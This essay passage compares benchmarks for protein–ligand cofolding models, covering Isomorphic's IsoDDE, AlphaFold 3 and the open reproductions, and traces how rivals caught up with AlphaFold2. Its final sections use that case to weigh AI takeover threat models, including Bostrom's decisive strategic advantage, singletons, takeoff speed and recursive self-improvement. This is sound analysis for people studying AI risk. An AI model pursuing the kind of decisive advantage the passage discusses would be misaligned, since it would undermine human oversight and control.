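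*Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* presents another independent benchmark, PoseBench. AlphaFold 3 did best overall on proteins with many known relatives, and Chai-1 did best on the others. AlphaFold 3's accuracy depended heavily on a large and varied alignment, while Chai-1's and Boltz-1's did not.

### Runs N' Poses

*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) introduced Runs N' Poses, a benchmark that tests how well cofolding models predict complexes unlike those in their training data. The team is mostly from the University of Basel and includes Torsten Schwede, who also co-wrote the account of CASP's procedure. The benchmark contains 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff of AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1.

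For each complex, the team looked for the most similar one in the training data. They calculated similarity by multiplying the share of the binding pocket that the two complexes have in common by how well their ligands overlap in shape and chemical features. If the complexes share 60% of the pocket and the ligands overlap by half, the similarity is 30 out of 100. A prediction counts as a success if the ligand's RMSD is below 2 Å and the accuracy of its distances to the surrounding protein atoms, measured by a version of lDDT, is above 0.8.

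All four models did worse as similarity fell. IPT Online's *Co-Folding Models* describes the decline as nearly linear, with success falling to about 20% for the most novel ligand positions. AlphaFold 3 did slightly better than the other three overall but was not the best on every complex.

Škrinjar and colleagues conclude that the models largely memorise ligand positions. The models usually predicted the protein correctly, including the shape of the pocket, but placed the ligand in it incorrectly. Even in the similarity range of 30 to 40, the closest training complex shared on average more than 60% of its protein sequence with the test complex. The models also did better on ligands that occur in many PDB structures, such as the helper molecules that many enzymes need. When the team excluded these ligands, success fell more steadily as similarity decreased.

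This also suggests that earlier tests were too easy. In its validation, DeepMind had treated a protein as new if it shared no more than 40% of its sequence with any training protein, and had used a similar rule for ligands. Škrinjar and colleagues found complexes that passed these thresholds even though the training data contained a very similar ligand in a very similar pocket.

Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more PDB entries than Boltz-1. As a result, more of the test complexes resembled its training data, but it did no better than Boltz-1 on those that did not.

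*MIRAGE* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a smaller experiment. With an alignment, Boltz-2 placed the ligand correctly in 66% of 50 complexes from familiar protein families and in 46% of 50 from new ones. Without an alignment, its success rate stayed at 66% for familiar families but fell to 2% for new ones, apparently because its weights already contained the information required for the familiar families.

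The models also don't reliably find unusual binding sites. Some drugs attach to a protein away from its main pocket. When Walters tested Boltz-2 on such drugs, it put most of them in the main pocket, typically 10 to 20 Å from where they belong. Researchers at AstraZeneca had seen the same problem with Boltz-1 and other models. The reason may be that the PDB has hundreds of ligands in main pockets and only a few in these other sites.

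*Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (September 2026) reports that newer models do no better than AlphaFold 3 on the most novel complexes in Runs N' Poses. The table lists these results alongside the independent tests. "Pocket correct" means a score above 0.8 on another version of lDDT, and a cluster is a group of similar complexes.

| Test | AlphaFold 3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Mac1, ligand in the right area | 92% | Boltz-2 91%, Chai-1 90% |
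| Runs N' Poses, pocket correct | 92% | Protenix 91%, Boltz-1 91%, Chai-1 90% |
| Same, one complex per cluster | 87% | Protenix 83%, Boltz-1 83%, Chai-1 82% |
| Runs N' Poses, ligand correct, most novel complexes | 28.9% | ESMFold2 27.8%, Protenix 21.1%, OpenDDE 15.6% |

The four percentages in the last row all correspond to whole numbers out of 90. If there were 90 cases, AlphaFold 3 beat ESMFold2 by one case and Protenix by seven. Its lead over ESMFold2 could easily be luck, and its lead over Protenix isn't certain either. But on the hardest ligands, at least, the result doesn't support ByteDance's claim that Protenix has overtaken AlphaFold 3.

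On ligands, the best open models nearly match AlphaFold 3, perhaps trailing it by a few points, and they share its main weakness.

### Isomorphic's private system

On 10 February 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced its Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE) and claimed large improvements on this weakness. The company reported more than twice AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the most novel complexes in Runs N' Poses. Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial acelera la creación de nuevos medicamentos* (2026) gives IsoDDE's accuracy on these complexes as 50%, more than 26 points above AlphaFold 3's.

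That figure is based on few complexes. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public version of the benchmark, has 76 in its most novel group. With a sample that small, chance alone could shift the difference between two models by about 15 points in either direction. A 26-point difference is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

Isomorphic also reported that IsoDDE reached high accuracy on antibodies bound to their targets 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2. If these figures are right, AlphaFold 3 did so more than eight times as often as Boltz-2, even though the two performed almost equally well on Mac1's ligands. The company also claims that IsoDDE predicts binding affinity better than both Boltz-2 and the physics-based methods.

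AlQuraishi, who is working on open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. He was most impressed by its performance on molecules very different from the training data. He inferred that Isomorphic must have done "something pretty novel", though he added that "we know nothing of the details".

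The company intends to keep it that way. Its president, Max Jaderberg, attributed the results to computing, data and algorithms, and said the models were "profoundly different" from other efforts. The 27-page technical report gives outsiders little idea of how to achieve similar results. DeepMind's talk in December 2020 also gave few details, but it mentioned ideas that Baker's laboratory could use.

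Isomorphic has strong commercial reasons for secrecy, including drug-development deals with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. Buntz (2026) argues in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’* that openness tends to disappear as AI models approach direct commercial value. In November 2026 Isomorphic raised another $5 billion, partly to develop its "proprietary drug design engine" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

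### How far outsiders can check

Isomorphic Labs tested IsoDDE on a public benchmark, so outsiders know which complexes it had to predict and how AlphaFold 3 does on them. They don't have IsoDDE's predictions; the public deposit of Isomorphic's *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE* (2026) contains one PDF. DeepMind, by contrast, published AlphaFold 3's predictions for PoseBusters with the AlphaFold 3 paper, even though it withheld the code. The Pharma Letter's company profile, *Isomorphic Labs*, notes that nobody has independently replicated IsoDDE's results.

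Releasing the predictions would let others check the scoring, but it would not show whether the test complexes were new to IsoDDE. Runs N' Poses measures novelty against public structures. Drug companies own thousands of unpublished ones, often hundreds for the same protein, and a model trained on some of these could have had structures in its training data that closely resemble complexes the benchmark counts as novel. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that the report followed "extensive efforts to partner with industry" and that outsiders can't tell how much any extra data contributed.

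Isomorphic's statements leave this open. Its director of machine learning, Michael Schaarschmidt, said that the company uses public data, synthetic data and sources it tries to license. Jaderberg said that other versions of IsoDDE, including some for work with partners, use different data from the version in the report, but the article doesn't say whether the report's version used private structures. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2 and now leads the company Boltz, doubts that private data was essential. His own team was still making gains with public data. He has an interest in public data being enough, but he also knows better than most people how much room for improvement there is.

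The way a company scores its model can also make a big difference. Genesis reported that Pearl succeeded on 84.7% of PoseBusters complexes, compared with 60.4% for AlphaFold 3. The AlphaFold 3 figure counts only the model's top-ranked prediction, while Pearl's appears to count the best of several attempts. When Genesis scored a single Pearl prediction chosen at random, the lead shrank from 24 points to about five.

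A blind test would be the best check on IsoDDE. Isomorphic could enter CASP, or predict complexes that drug companies have solved but not yet published. Isomorphic's more recent claims are even harder to check. Xinzhiyuan's *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷* (October 2026), a Chinese news story, relays a comparison in which IsoDDE optimises drug molecules for a protein identified only as "Target D". Clinical trials may provide the strongest outside evidence, but no one had taken an Isomorphic drug by August 2026, and a trial tests the drug rather than the accuracy of a structure prediction.

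### The open models after February 2026

IsoDDE probably reopened a gap. Isomorphic's numbers are unverified, but they cover several tasks, and specialists who would have quickly spotted an implausible claim found them credible. Scores on FoldBench, another public benchmark, are also consistent with a gap. Buntz reports about 76% for IsoDDE and 48% for AlphaFold 3 on antibodies bound to their targets. Biohub got 47% for AlphaFold 3, so the two tests were probably similar enough to compare. ESMFold2's 50% would then put it about 26 points behind IsoDDE.

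More open models came out in 2026. ByteDance published Protenix-v2 in April, and ESMFold2 followed in May. In July, *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) introduced OpenDDE, whose name looks like a response to Isomorphic's IsoDDE. According to *Calpha* (2026), OpenDDE is available to install and has the same training cutoff as AlphaFold 3. But it scored 15.6% on the most novel complexes in Runs N' Poses, about half of AlphaFold 3's score and less than a third of what Isomorphic claims for IsoDDE. Seven months after Isomorphic's announcement, none of the open models in that comparison had reached 30%.

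Secrecy is only one possible reason. Chai-1 came out four months after AlphaFold 3, but its developers had detailed pseudocode and could train on the same public structures as DeepMind. Groups trying to match IsoDDE don't have its method and can't be sure that public data is enough. If Corso is right about the data, the open groups mainly have to find better methods, and they now know that a much higher score is possible. Walters made the same point about Pearl, arguing that "simply doing it will inspire others to figure it out".

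If private structures turn out to matter, catching up will be slower and more expensive. Walters describes two projects that aim to make more structures available for training. The AI Structural Biology Network lets drug companies train a shared model without showing each other their structures. OpenBind, led by the University of Oxford and the Diamond Light Source, a British X-ray facility, aims to produce 500,000 new structures within five years.

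## How close each system came, how soon, and what it borrowed

The groups that followed AlphaFold2 mostly chose their own test proteins, so their claims are hard to compare directly. Scores measured by other groups help, and several exist for RoseTTAFold, the only competitive system that outsiders built before DeepMind published its method.

### RoseTTAFold's scores in other groups' tests

Mirdita and colleagues included RoseTTAFold's network in their ColabFold benchmark on CASP14. It averaged a TM-score of 0.754, compared with 0.888 for AlphaFold2. On the free-modelling targets, RoseTTAFold scored 0.62 and AlphaFold2 scored 0.79.

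AlphaFold2 had an advantage in that test because it used templates and its own alignments, while RoseTTAFold used ColabFold's alignments and no templates. But when AlphaFold2's network was given the same input as RoseTTAFold, it did as well overall as it had with its own input, and slightly better on the free-modelling targets. So the difference between the two systems, about 0.13 overall and 0.21 on the free-modelling targets, came from their networks. Those figures imply a difference of roughly 0.10 on the remaining targets.

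Mirdita and colleagues had no obvious reason to make RoseTTAFold look bad, since Sergey Ovchinnikov, one of ColabFold's leaders, had also worked on it. They used its more accurate pyRosetta version.

Two other groups got nearly the same average for RoseTTAFold on CASP14. *LightRoseTTA*, a paper on a smaller predictor, gives 0.751. Wu, Jing and colleagues (2022) report 0.744 in *Improving protein structure prediction using templates and sequence embedding*. They belong to the group of Jinbo Xu, who built RaptorX. They gave every method the same alignments, and their figures for AlphaFold2 average about 0.87.

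On Xu's free-modelling domains, RoseTTAFold had an average GDT_TS of 57, compared with 76 for AlphaFold2. For a protein without a template, AlphaFold2 therefore typically produced an accurate fold and RoseTTAFold only an approximate one.

### Why the gap looks smaller on CAMEO

When Lin and colleagues tested the two systems on CAMEO proteins, RoseTTAFold trailed by only 0.06, less than half the gap in ColabFold's benchmark. The results from Xu's group help explain why, because they separate the proteins by difficulty:

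| Test proteins | RoseTTAFold | RoseTTAFold with templates | AlphaFold2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP14, free modelling (23) | 0.652 | 0.645 | 0.806 |
| CASP14, borderline (14) | 0.736 | 0.716 | 0.882 |
| CASP14, difficult templates (28) | 0.726 | 0.751 | 0.845 |
| CASP14, easy templates (26) | 0.848 | 0.872 | 0.933 |
| CAMEO, hard (18) | 0.574 | 0.591 | 0.773 |
| CAMEO, medium (77) | 0.722 | 0.758 | 0.839 |
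| CAMEO, easy (88) | 0.857 | 0.889 | 0.927 |

With templates, RoseTTAFold was about 0.04 behind AlphaFold2 on the easy CAMEO proteins and 0.18 behind on the hard ones. CAMEO sorts targets by how well predictors did on them, which may exaggerate the gap on the hard ones. Nearly half of the CAMEO proteins were easy and a tenth were hard, so the average shows little of the gap on the hard ones. By comparison, a quarter of the domains in CASP14 were free-modelling targets.

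Templates raised RoseTTAFold's average on CAMEO from 0.77 to 0.80, because most CAMEO proteins have a good template, but did not help on free-modelling targets. ColabFold's benchmark ran RoseTTAFold without templates, which widened its gap to AlphaFold2, since AlphaFold2 lost almost nothing without them.

How each group searched for related sequences had a smaller effect. Xu's group used HHblits and Jackhmmer, slower programs of the kind AlphaFold2 uses, and found a gap of 0.15 between AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold on free-modelling domains. With ColabFold's MMseqs2 alignments, the gap was 0.21, because AlphaFold2 scored a little higher and RoseTTAFold a little lower. Part of the difference may come from the choice of proteins, as ColabFold's developers counted 28 domains as free-modelling and Xu's group counted 23. ColabFold's developers also tuned their search on these targets, which may have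 favoured AlphaFold2 if they judged the results by its predictions.

A claim of "AlphaFold2-level accuracy" therefore means little unless it names the test. Lin and colleagues say that ESMFold matches AlphaFold2 on more than half of the proteins, but they use a generous definition that counts any difference in lDDT below 0.05 as a match. This result is compatible with ESMFold scoring much lower than AlphaFold2 on CASP14. A biologist may not notice the difference on a well-studied protein but probably will on an unusual one.

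### CASP15 without DeepMind

CASP15 released its targets between 2 May and 29 July 2022. DeepMind did not enter, so Elofsson's group ran standard AlphaFold2 on every target as a baseline, according to Kryshtafovych and colleagues' overview of the round.

*Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues, 2023) ranked 118 groups on their predictions for single proteins. Baker's laboratory came 28th with its own network, the best result for any method that the assessors considered entirely independent of AlphaFold2. The 27 groups above it therefore all used AlphaFold2 in some way. Most of them probably ran DeepMind's weights, because retrained versions were only just becoming available.

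The Baker laboratory's rank may overstate the gap, because many of the higher-ranked groups ran much the same network with different settings. Sources also disagree about which network the laboratory used. Simpkin and colleagues name RoseTTAFold2, while Kryshtafovych and colleagues specify the original version and add that version 2 came out later. This matters for the claim of independence because RoseTTAFold2 was trained on AlphaFold2's predictions.

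The leading groups did better than the standard AlphaFold2 program. PEZYFoldings, which came first, had a median GDT_TS of 89.7, compared with 85.9 for the standard program. It scored at least 90 on about half of its targets, up from about a third for the standard program. The best groups typically generated many more predictions per protein and tried several alignments. For T1130, an aphid protein with no known relatives in the main databases, a few groups apparently found more sequences in the supporting information of a published paper and made good models.

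When the organisers asked DeepMind about the baseline's weak results, DeepMind ran the targets itself and did about as well as the best entries. Outsiders had become as good as DeepMind at using AlphaFold2, but the best results still came from DeepMind's model.

ESMFold came 74th, partly because it submitted predictions for only 93 of the 109 scored domains and the ranking adds up points over all targets. Its median GDT_TS on the domains it attempted was 77.7, still eight points below the AlphaFold2 baseline. According to Elofsson, the standard AlphaFold2 program beat more than half of the groups.

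ESMFold also fell further behind on proteins with fewer known relatives. ESMFold's and OmegaFold's developers had hoped that language models would have an advantage on such proteins, but the CASP15 results showed no sign of one. OmegaFold was not one of the two language-model entries, so CASP15 did not test the claim that it beats AlphaFold2 on orphan proteins.

### Two starting dates

The table below shows how long after DeepMind's announcement on 30 November 2020 each system appeared, and how long after DeepMind released the paper, code and weights on 15 July 2021. The later date is fairer to groups that needed the release, but it doesn't apply to RoseTTAFold.

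For RoseTTAFold, RoseTTAFold2, ESMFold and OmegaFold, the accuracy column uses the TM-scores that Apple's researchers compiled for SimpleFold, because those scores cover all four systems on the same proteins. The researchers found a wider gap between RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold2 on CASP14 than other groups did, perhaps because they scored whole proteins instead of separate domains. For the other systems, the column uses the developers' own tests.

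| System | Date | Months from announcement | Months from release | Accuracy compared with AlphaFold2 | What it took from DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | June 2021 (preprint) | 6.5 | before release | 0.19 lower on CASP14, 0.08 lower on CAMEO | Ideas from the talk |
| AlphaFold2 itself | July 2021 (release) | 7.5 | 0 | The same model | Everything released |
| ColabFold | August 2021 (preprint) | 8.5 | 1 | Equal | Weights and code |
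| Uni-Fold | April 2022 (reported result) | 16.5 | 9 | Equal | Design and code |
| HelixFold | July 2022 (preprint) | 19.5 | 12 | Equal to within about a point | Design and code |
| ESMFold | July 2022 (preprint) | 19.5 | 12 | 0.14 lower on CASP14, 0.01 lower on CAMEO | Parts of the design, losses, 12 million predicted structures |
| OmegaFold | July 2022 (preprint) | 19.5 | 12 | 0.15 lower on CASP14, 0.06 lower on CAMEO | Ideas from the design, main loss |
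| OpenFold | November 2022 (preprint) | 23.5 | 16 | Equal | Design, 270,000 predicted structures |
| RoseTTAFold2 | May 2023 (preprint) | 30 | 22.5 | 0.04 lower on CASP14, equal on CAMEO | Recycling, main loss, predicted structures |

OpenFold came out earlier than its preprint date suggests. Elofsson dates the weights of both OpenFold and Uni-Fold to mid-2022, which fits the release of Uni-Fold's PyTorch version on 1 August. OpenFold's finished model probably dates from that summer at the earliest, because Ahdritz and colleagues were still training it during much of CASP15.

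If we date the systems by the release of their weights, OpenFold, Uni-Fold, HelixFold and ESMFold arrived at about the same time, and the four-month gap between OpenFold and the others mostly disappears. RoseTTAFold's lag also shrinks, to five and a half months, if we date it by its start on CAMEO.

### What counts as a match

The answer to how long it took to catch up with AlphaFold2 ranges from six months to never, depending on what counts as catching up:

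- **Coming closer than anyone else had.** RoseTTAFold did this in 6.5 months, with a substantial gap remaining on difficult proteins.
- **Making equally accurate predictions.** Outsiders could do this after 7.5 months, when DeepMind gave them the model, and ColabFold made it easy a month later.
- **Training new weights that are equally accurate.** Uni-Fold's developers reported this after about 16.5 months. By mid-2022, after 19 or 20 months, outsiders could download retrained weights. Counted from the release, these lags are about nine months and a year.
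- **Matching AlphaFold2 on familiar proteins with a different input.** ESMFold came close after about 19.5 months, or a year after the release.
- **Matching it on difficult proteins with a different design.** None of the systems in the table did this. RoseTTAFold2 came closest, after two and a half years.

The best estimate of how long it took to retrain AlphaFold2 is probably a year, counted from the release. That includes writing training code and computing alignments, but not the time it would have taken to work out the design. DeepMind's lead is better measured from the announcement, but after July 2021 that lead depended partly on what DeepMind had chosen to release.

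### Parity and the published recipe

RoseTTAFold, the first outside system, did not match AlphaFold2's accuracy. The systems that did match it in their developers' tests all used DeepMind's published method. ColabFold ran the released weights, while Uni-Fold, HelixFold and OpenFold followed the published design closely. RoseTTAFold2 matched AlphaFold2 on the CAMEO benchmark only after its developers had borrowed heavily from AlphaFold2.

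The groups that reached parity had both more information and much more time than RoseTTAFold's developers, so this pattern does not prove that the recipe was necessary.

The predictor from Xu's group came out in November 2022, about 16 months after DeepMind's release, so Wu, Jing and colleagues had as long to study the AlphaFold2 paper as OpenFold's developers did. The group borrowed recycling from AlphaFold2 but processed the alignment much as RoseTTAFold's two-track network does. They also added a language model that Meta had trained on alignments, and found templates with their own search program.

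Their best version averaged about 0.80 on the 91 CASP14 domains, above the 0.75 that RoseTTAFold scored with templates but well below AlphaFold2's 0.87. More time and access to the paper were evidently not enough on their own to match AlphaFold2. The evidence is limited, though, because the group was studying how much templates and language models help, not trying to build the best possible predictor.

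OmegaFold and ESMFold were also developed with access to the AlphaFold2 paper, but were less accurate than AlphaFold2 on difficult proteins. They did not use multiple sequence alignments, which probably explains most of the gap. Copying AlphaFold2 closely seems to be the surest way to match it. Reproductions of AlphaFold 3 came close to its accuracy within months of its paper, and their developers had detailed pseudocode to follow.

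Borrowing predicted structures seems to have mattered less than borrowing AlphaFold2's design. OpenFold's short training runs and the reduced version of ESMFold both did fairly well without predicted structures, though neither test shows whether the finished model would have been as accurate without them.

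## What the catch-up says about how long an AI lead lasts

People who worry about advanced AI often ask whether the first group to build a very capable system could stay ahead permanently. That depends partly on how fast rivals can copy a breakthrough, and the race to catch up with AlphaFold2 is a well-documented example. But it is a single example from a narrow field, so it is a poor guide to general-purpose AI unless the two races are alike in the ways that affect how long a lead lasts.

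### Bostrom's argument about lags

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He asked whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world. If the project used that lead to block every rival, it would create what he called a singleton, a world with a single power in charge.

The argument depends on how the lag between the leading project and the next one compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts a week and the runner-up is six months behind, the leader finishes before the runner-up starts. If it lasts ten years, several projects go through it at the same time. *The polarity problem*, a draft paper on whether power would end up with one AI system or many, also compares how fast the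 first system gains power with how far the next one lags behind.

Rivals took six and a half months to get close to AlphaFold2's accuracy and about 16 months to report an equally accurate model of their own. This is some evidence about how long a lead lasts, but not about how fast an AI takeoff would be. A lag of that length would be far too long for rivals to catch up during a one-week takeoff, but would hardly matter in a ten-year one.

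Bostrom thought the leading project might win "even if the takeoff is not fast", because he expected progress to speed up sharply after a "crossover" point, when AI does most of the work of improving itself. According to *Superintelligence* (2020), a blog's summary of the relevant chapter of his book, a lead of a few months could give a superintelligent system enough time to deal with potential competitors.

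AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* summarizes the usual objection to its thesis, then argues against it. According to the objection, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project is unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. That project's innovations also spread through trade and theft, so other projects are always "only slightly less powerful". The catch-up with AlphaFold2 seems to support this objection.

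### What Christiano, Yudkowsky and Shulman said

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated these questions in September 2021, two months after DeepMind released AlphaFold2. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, with many competitors, while Yudkowsky expected at least one abrupt and probably fatal jump.

Yudkowsky used AlphaFold2 as an example of a jump. He argued that most of its parts had precedents in the field, but only DeepMind knew how to combine them. He also counted it as evidence against the economist Robin Hanson, whose view, as Yudkowsky understood it, implied that somebody else would have built a system 90% as good first. He thought neither version of AlphaFold had made much practical difference yet, because regulation held up new medicines far more than science did.

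Christiano replied that he had no idea what AlphaFold2 was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and he guessed that its value was small. He thought big jumps mostly happen where few people have invested. His main example was DeepMind's Go program, which replaced the work of individual programmers with that of a large laboratory. He expected that by the time AI could transform the world, companies would have spent so much on it that pulling far ahead would be difficult. He also expected a system that could improve itself explosively in a month to arrive years before one that could do it in a day.

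Carl Shulman, another researcher, mostly took Christiano's side, though he did not discuss AlphaFold. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, he pointed to data that AI Impacts had collected on sudden jumps in the history of technology, in which nuclear weapons were an extreme case. He said he would think Yudkowsky was right if one local discovery, rather than more spending, caused a huge kink in the progress of automated programming or competition mathematics. The discovery would have to matter far more than the transformer, the network design behind current language models.

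The history of protein prediction supports Yudkowsky's claim that DeepMind made a jump. In 2018 AlQuraishi expected typical errors to fall to about 4 Å by 2022. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* he noted that the second-best group in 2020 was roughly on that course, while DeepMind was years ahead of it. But the history also fits Christiano's explanation, because AlQuraishi had complained in 2018 that drug companies weren't investing in the problem, so DeepMind was competing mainly with small academic groups.

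The 2021 debate was mostly about whether anyone would be close behind the leader before a breakthrough, rather than how fast others would catch up afterwards. A large jump followed by a quick catch-up is compatible with much of what both men said.

### From proteins to a general conclusion

Someone who wants to draw a reassuring lesson from AlphaFold2 has to argue roughly as follows:

1. In November 2020 DeepMind had a large lead, which came from a breakthrough its rivals had not expected.
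2. Rivals came close within months and later trained equally accurate models.
3. The conditions that helped them also hold for general-purpose AI.
4. A leader cannot use its lead to get further ahead before its rivals arrive.
5. So a breakthrough in general-purpose AI will not give one project a lasting advantage.

The history is sound, provided it's clear that models as accurate as AlphaFold2 came only after DeepMind had published its method. The argument is weak where it claims that general-purpose AI offers rivals the same help and that a leader cannot use its lead to get further ahead.

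### The conditions that helped DeepMind's rivals

CASP14 showed everyone that the problem had a solution. Before it, AlQuraishi wrote, finding one might have taken a year or a century.

Frontier AI companies reveal the same thing whenever they release a model. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. About six and a half months later, on 31 March 2025, Google DeepMind's reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on a capabilities index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. That is as long as RoseTTAFold took, though Google may have been working on the idea already. The condition fails when a company keeps a system to itself, which a company hoping to dominate its rivals would have good reason to do.

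Baker's group also had DeepMind's talk, which lacked detail but gave the group five usable ideas. Rivals in 2026 have only partial access to a leader's ideas. The most capable models are closed, but companies often describe the general ideas behind them, and researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. A company can be more secretive, as Isomorphic has been about its private system. AlQuraishi pointed out that rivals also missed ideas because DeepMind tried many approaches internally and showed only the polished result. He thought that over ten years of ordinary academic research, several laboratories would have published those ideas and others along the way.

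The training data for protein structure prediction was public. Developers of general-purpose models can all use much of the text on the web, but they don't have access to a rival's records of how people use its products or the training material it commissions. They can partly make up for this by training on the leader's outputs, as ESMFold did with AlphaFold2's predictions. A company that sells access to its model can forbid this but may struggle to prevent it.

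Computing is the condition that has changed most. A university could perhaps have afforded to retrain AlphaFold2. Globaia, which publishes a dashboard of AI trends based largely on Epoch's data, says compute for AI grows fivefold each year. After three years at that rate, keeping up takes 125 times as much compute. No ordinary laboratory can do this, but a rich company can, even with a short delay. A rival that follows the same trend four months behind the leader still has 58% of the leader's compute, and one seven months behind has 39%.

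DeepMind also had a capable rival in Baker's laboratory, which already had working software and years of experience. A big enough lead can discourage such rivals from competing. In December 2020, AlQuraishi warned academics that the field had become very risky for them and that competing with DeepMind on the same problems seemed redundant. Even so, he later worked on open versions of AlphaFold himself. The leader in general-purpose AI clearly has capable rivals too, more so than DeepMind did in protein structure prediction. Globaia counts 12 times since March 2023 that the top score on Epoch's index passed from one laboratory to another.

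Lastly, DeepMind was willing to publish, while the developers of the best general-purpose models are mostly unwilling to release their weights and full training methods. Other developers with nearly as good models do release weights, which partly makes up for this. As ColabFold did, these releases help most people by letting them run and adapt a good model. They are less useful to a group that wants to train the next one, because it can't learn from the weights alone how the developer produced them.

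The 2026 race has stronger competitors than the protein race did, but it costs far more to enter and the leaders share less. So a university group is much less likely to catch up, though another large company may be more likely to.

### Lead times among general AI models

Leads in general-purpose AI can also be measured directly, rather than inferred from protein models. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, led Epoch's index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead has changed hands 17 times since then, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. Gemini 2.5 Pro then overtook o1, but OpenAI's next model passed it after only 16 days.

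These figures are for single models, and a laboratory's new model often replaces its own earlier one at the top. If we count only changes between laboratories, each stay at the top since GPT-4 has lasted between two and three months on average.

Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by 14 points a year, or about two points in seven weeks. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Gemini 2.5 Pro is more than twice that wide, at 4.7 points (142.6 to 147.3), and it overlaps with o1's interval. A new leader may therefore be ahead only by chance.

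The gap between countries has lasted much longer. Epoch AI reports that American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023, while Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. American developers as a group have therefore been in front for more than three years, even though no single model stays there for long. A lead of a few months can last for years because the leader keeps improving too.

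Models with downloadable weights are closer. According to Epoch AI, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The four-month lag may make the open models look closer than they are. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take almost seven months to rise by eight points. The closed models have probably advanced in jumps, passing the open models' current level fairly recently and gaining a lot since. A rival has to close the gap in ability, and the lag is a good guide to how long that takes only if the rival can progress as fast as the leader did.

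### Two readings of the protein case

The optimistic view is that AI leads shrink within months because ideas spread. Baker's group came close to matching AlphaFold2 using little more than a talk that gave few details. GPT-4 is better evidence for this view than anything in protein prediction, because OpenAI published neither its architecture nor its weights, and a rival still overtook it in about a year.

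The other reading is that DeepMind's lead ended because DeepMind published its method. No outside system matched AlphaFold2 before then. AlQuraishi's guess that the same advance would have taken at least five or six years without DeepMind supports this reading, as does Isomorphic's private system, if its reported scores are right.

For proteins, the second reading fits the evidence better. That does not show that secrecy is enough to protect a lead, because the difference between AlphaFold2 and GPT-4 probably comes mostly from who their rivals were. DeepMind's rivals in early 2021 were a university laboratory and some volunteers, while OpenAI's included companies with large research staffs and plenty of money. A secretive leader can expect to stay ahead of much weaker rivals for years, but its lead over equals seems to last a few months, perhaps a year, unless it can widen that lead.

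### Matching a score and making the next advance

A benchmark lag measures how long others take to reach a level the leader has already reached, but Bostrom's argument depends on who reaches the next level, and how soon. Outsiders could match AlphaFold2 by running it on the day DeepMind released it, but they could not yet retrain it, let alone design its successor.

Several groups had matched AlphaFold2 on its original task by mid-2022, but DeepMind and Isomorphic still made the next large jump in accuracy with AlphaFold 3 in 2024, and Isomorphic apparently made another in 2026. Other groups made some advances first, such as Boltz-2's predictions of binding strength.

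A rival can match the leader's score without matching the ability behind it. It can train on the leader's outputs, which gives it the results of the leader's research but not the skills that produced them, or it can follow a published method. It also knows which approach works, so it can skip the leader's failed experiments. But unless it has run many experiments of its own, it will be no better than anyone else at finding the next approach. None of this gives it the leader's staff or organisation. AlQuraishi credited DeepMind's success largely to its people and to an organisation in which experienced professionals worked for years towards one goal.

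Release dates are also an imperfect measure of a lead, because a company may be using a better model internally while rivals catch up with the one it sells. Its rivals may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

AlphaFold2 was also easy to catch up with because its accuracy on single proteins was already near the maximum, which left DeepMind little room to extend its lead. General-purpose AI has no obvious limit of this kind. Epoch's index combines more than fifty benchmarks partly so that it can still distinguish between models that have reached top scores on individual tests.

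### When AI speeds up AI research

All of this assumes that being ahead doesn't itself help the leader extend its lead. That assumption may fail if an AI system can do AI research. The leader could use its best model to build a better one, use that one to build the next, and pull away before its rivals have copied the first.

*Superintelligence 6*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, explains the mechanism. Bostrom divides the effort and skill that go into improving a system, which he calls optimisation power, by the difficulty of improving it further, which he calls recalcitrance:

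rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

After the crossover, most of the optimisation power comes from the AI itself, so each improvement also speeds up the next. Progress then accelerates unless recalcitrance rises fast enough to offset this. The guide calls the case for a fairly fast takeoff one of the most controversial arguments in the book, and its writer doubts that the argument works.

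A rival can fall far behind in output while staying only a few months behind in time, if progress accelerates enough. When a leader's output doubles every year and a rival follows the same path four months behind, the leader always has about 1.3 times the rival's output. But suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before (a year, then six months, then three), much as in Christiano's own sketch of a takeoff. With the same four-month lag, the leader has 1.3 times the rival's output after its first doubling, 2.2 times after its third and six times after its fifth, less than two years from the start.

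Agreeing that progress is smooth doesn't settle whether one project could win. Shulman agreed with Christiano that technology advances smoothly, but he also thought that broadly human-level AI would lead to an "intelligence explosion" in less than a year. Even the four-month lag of today's open models would be more than a third of that time.

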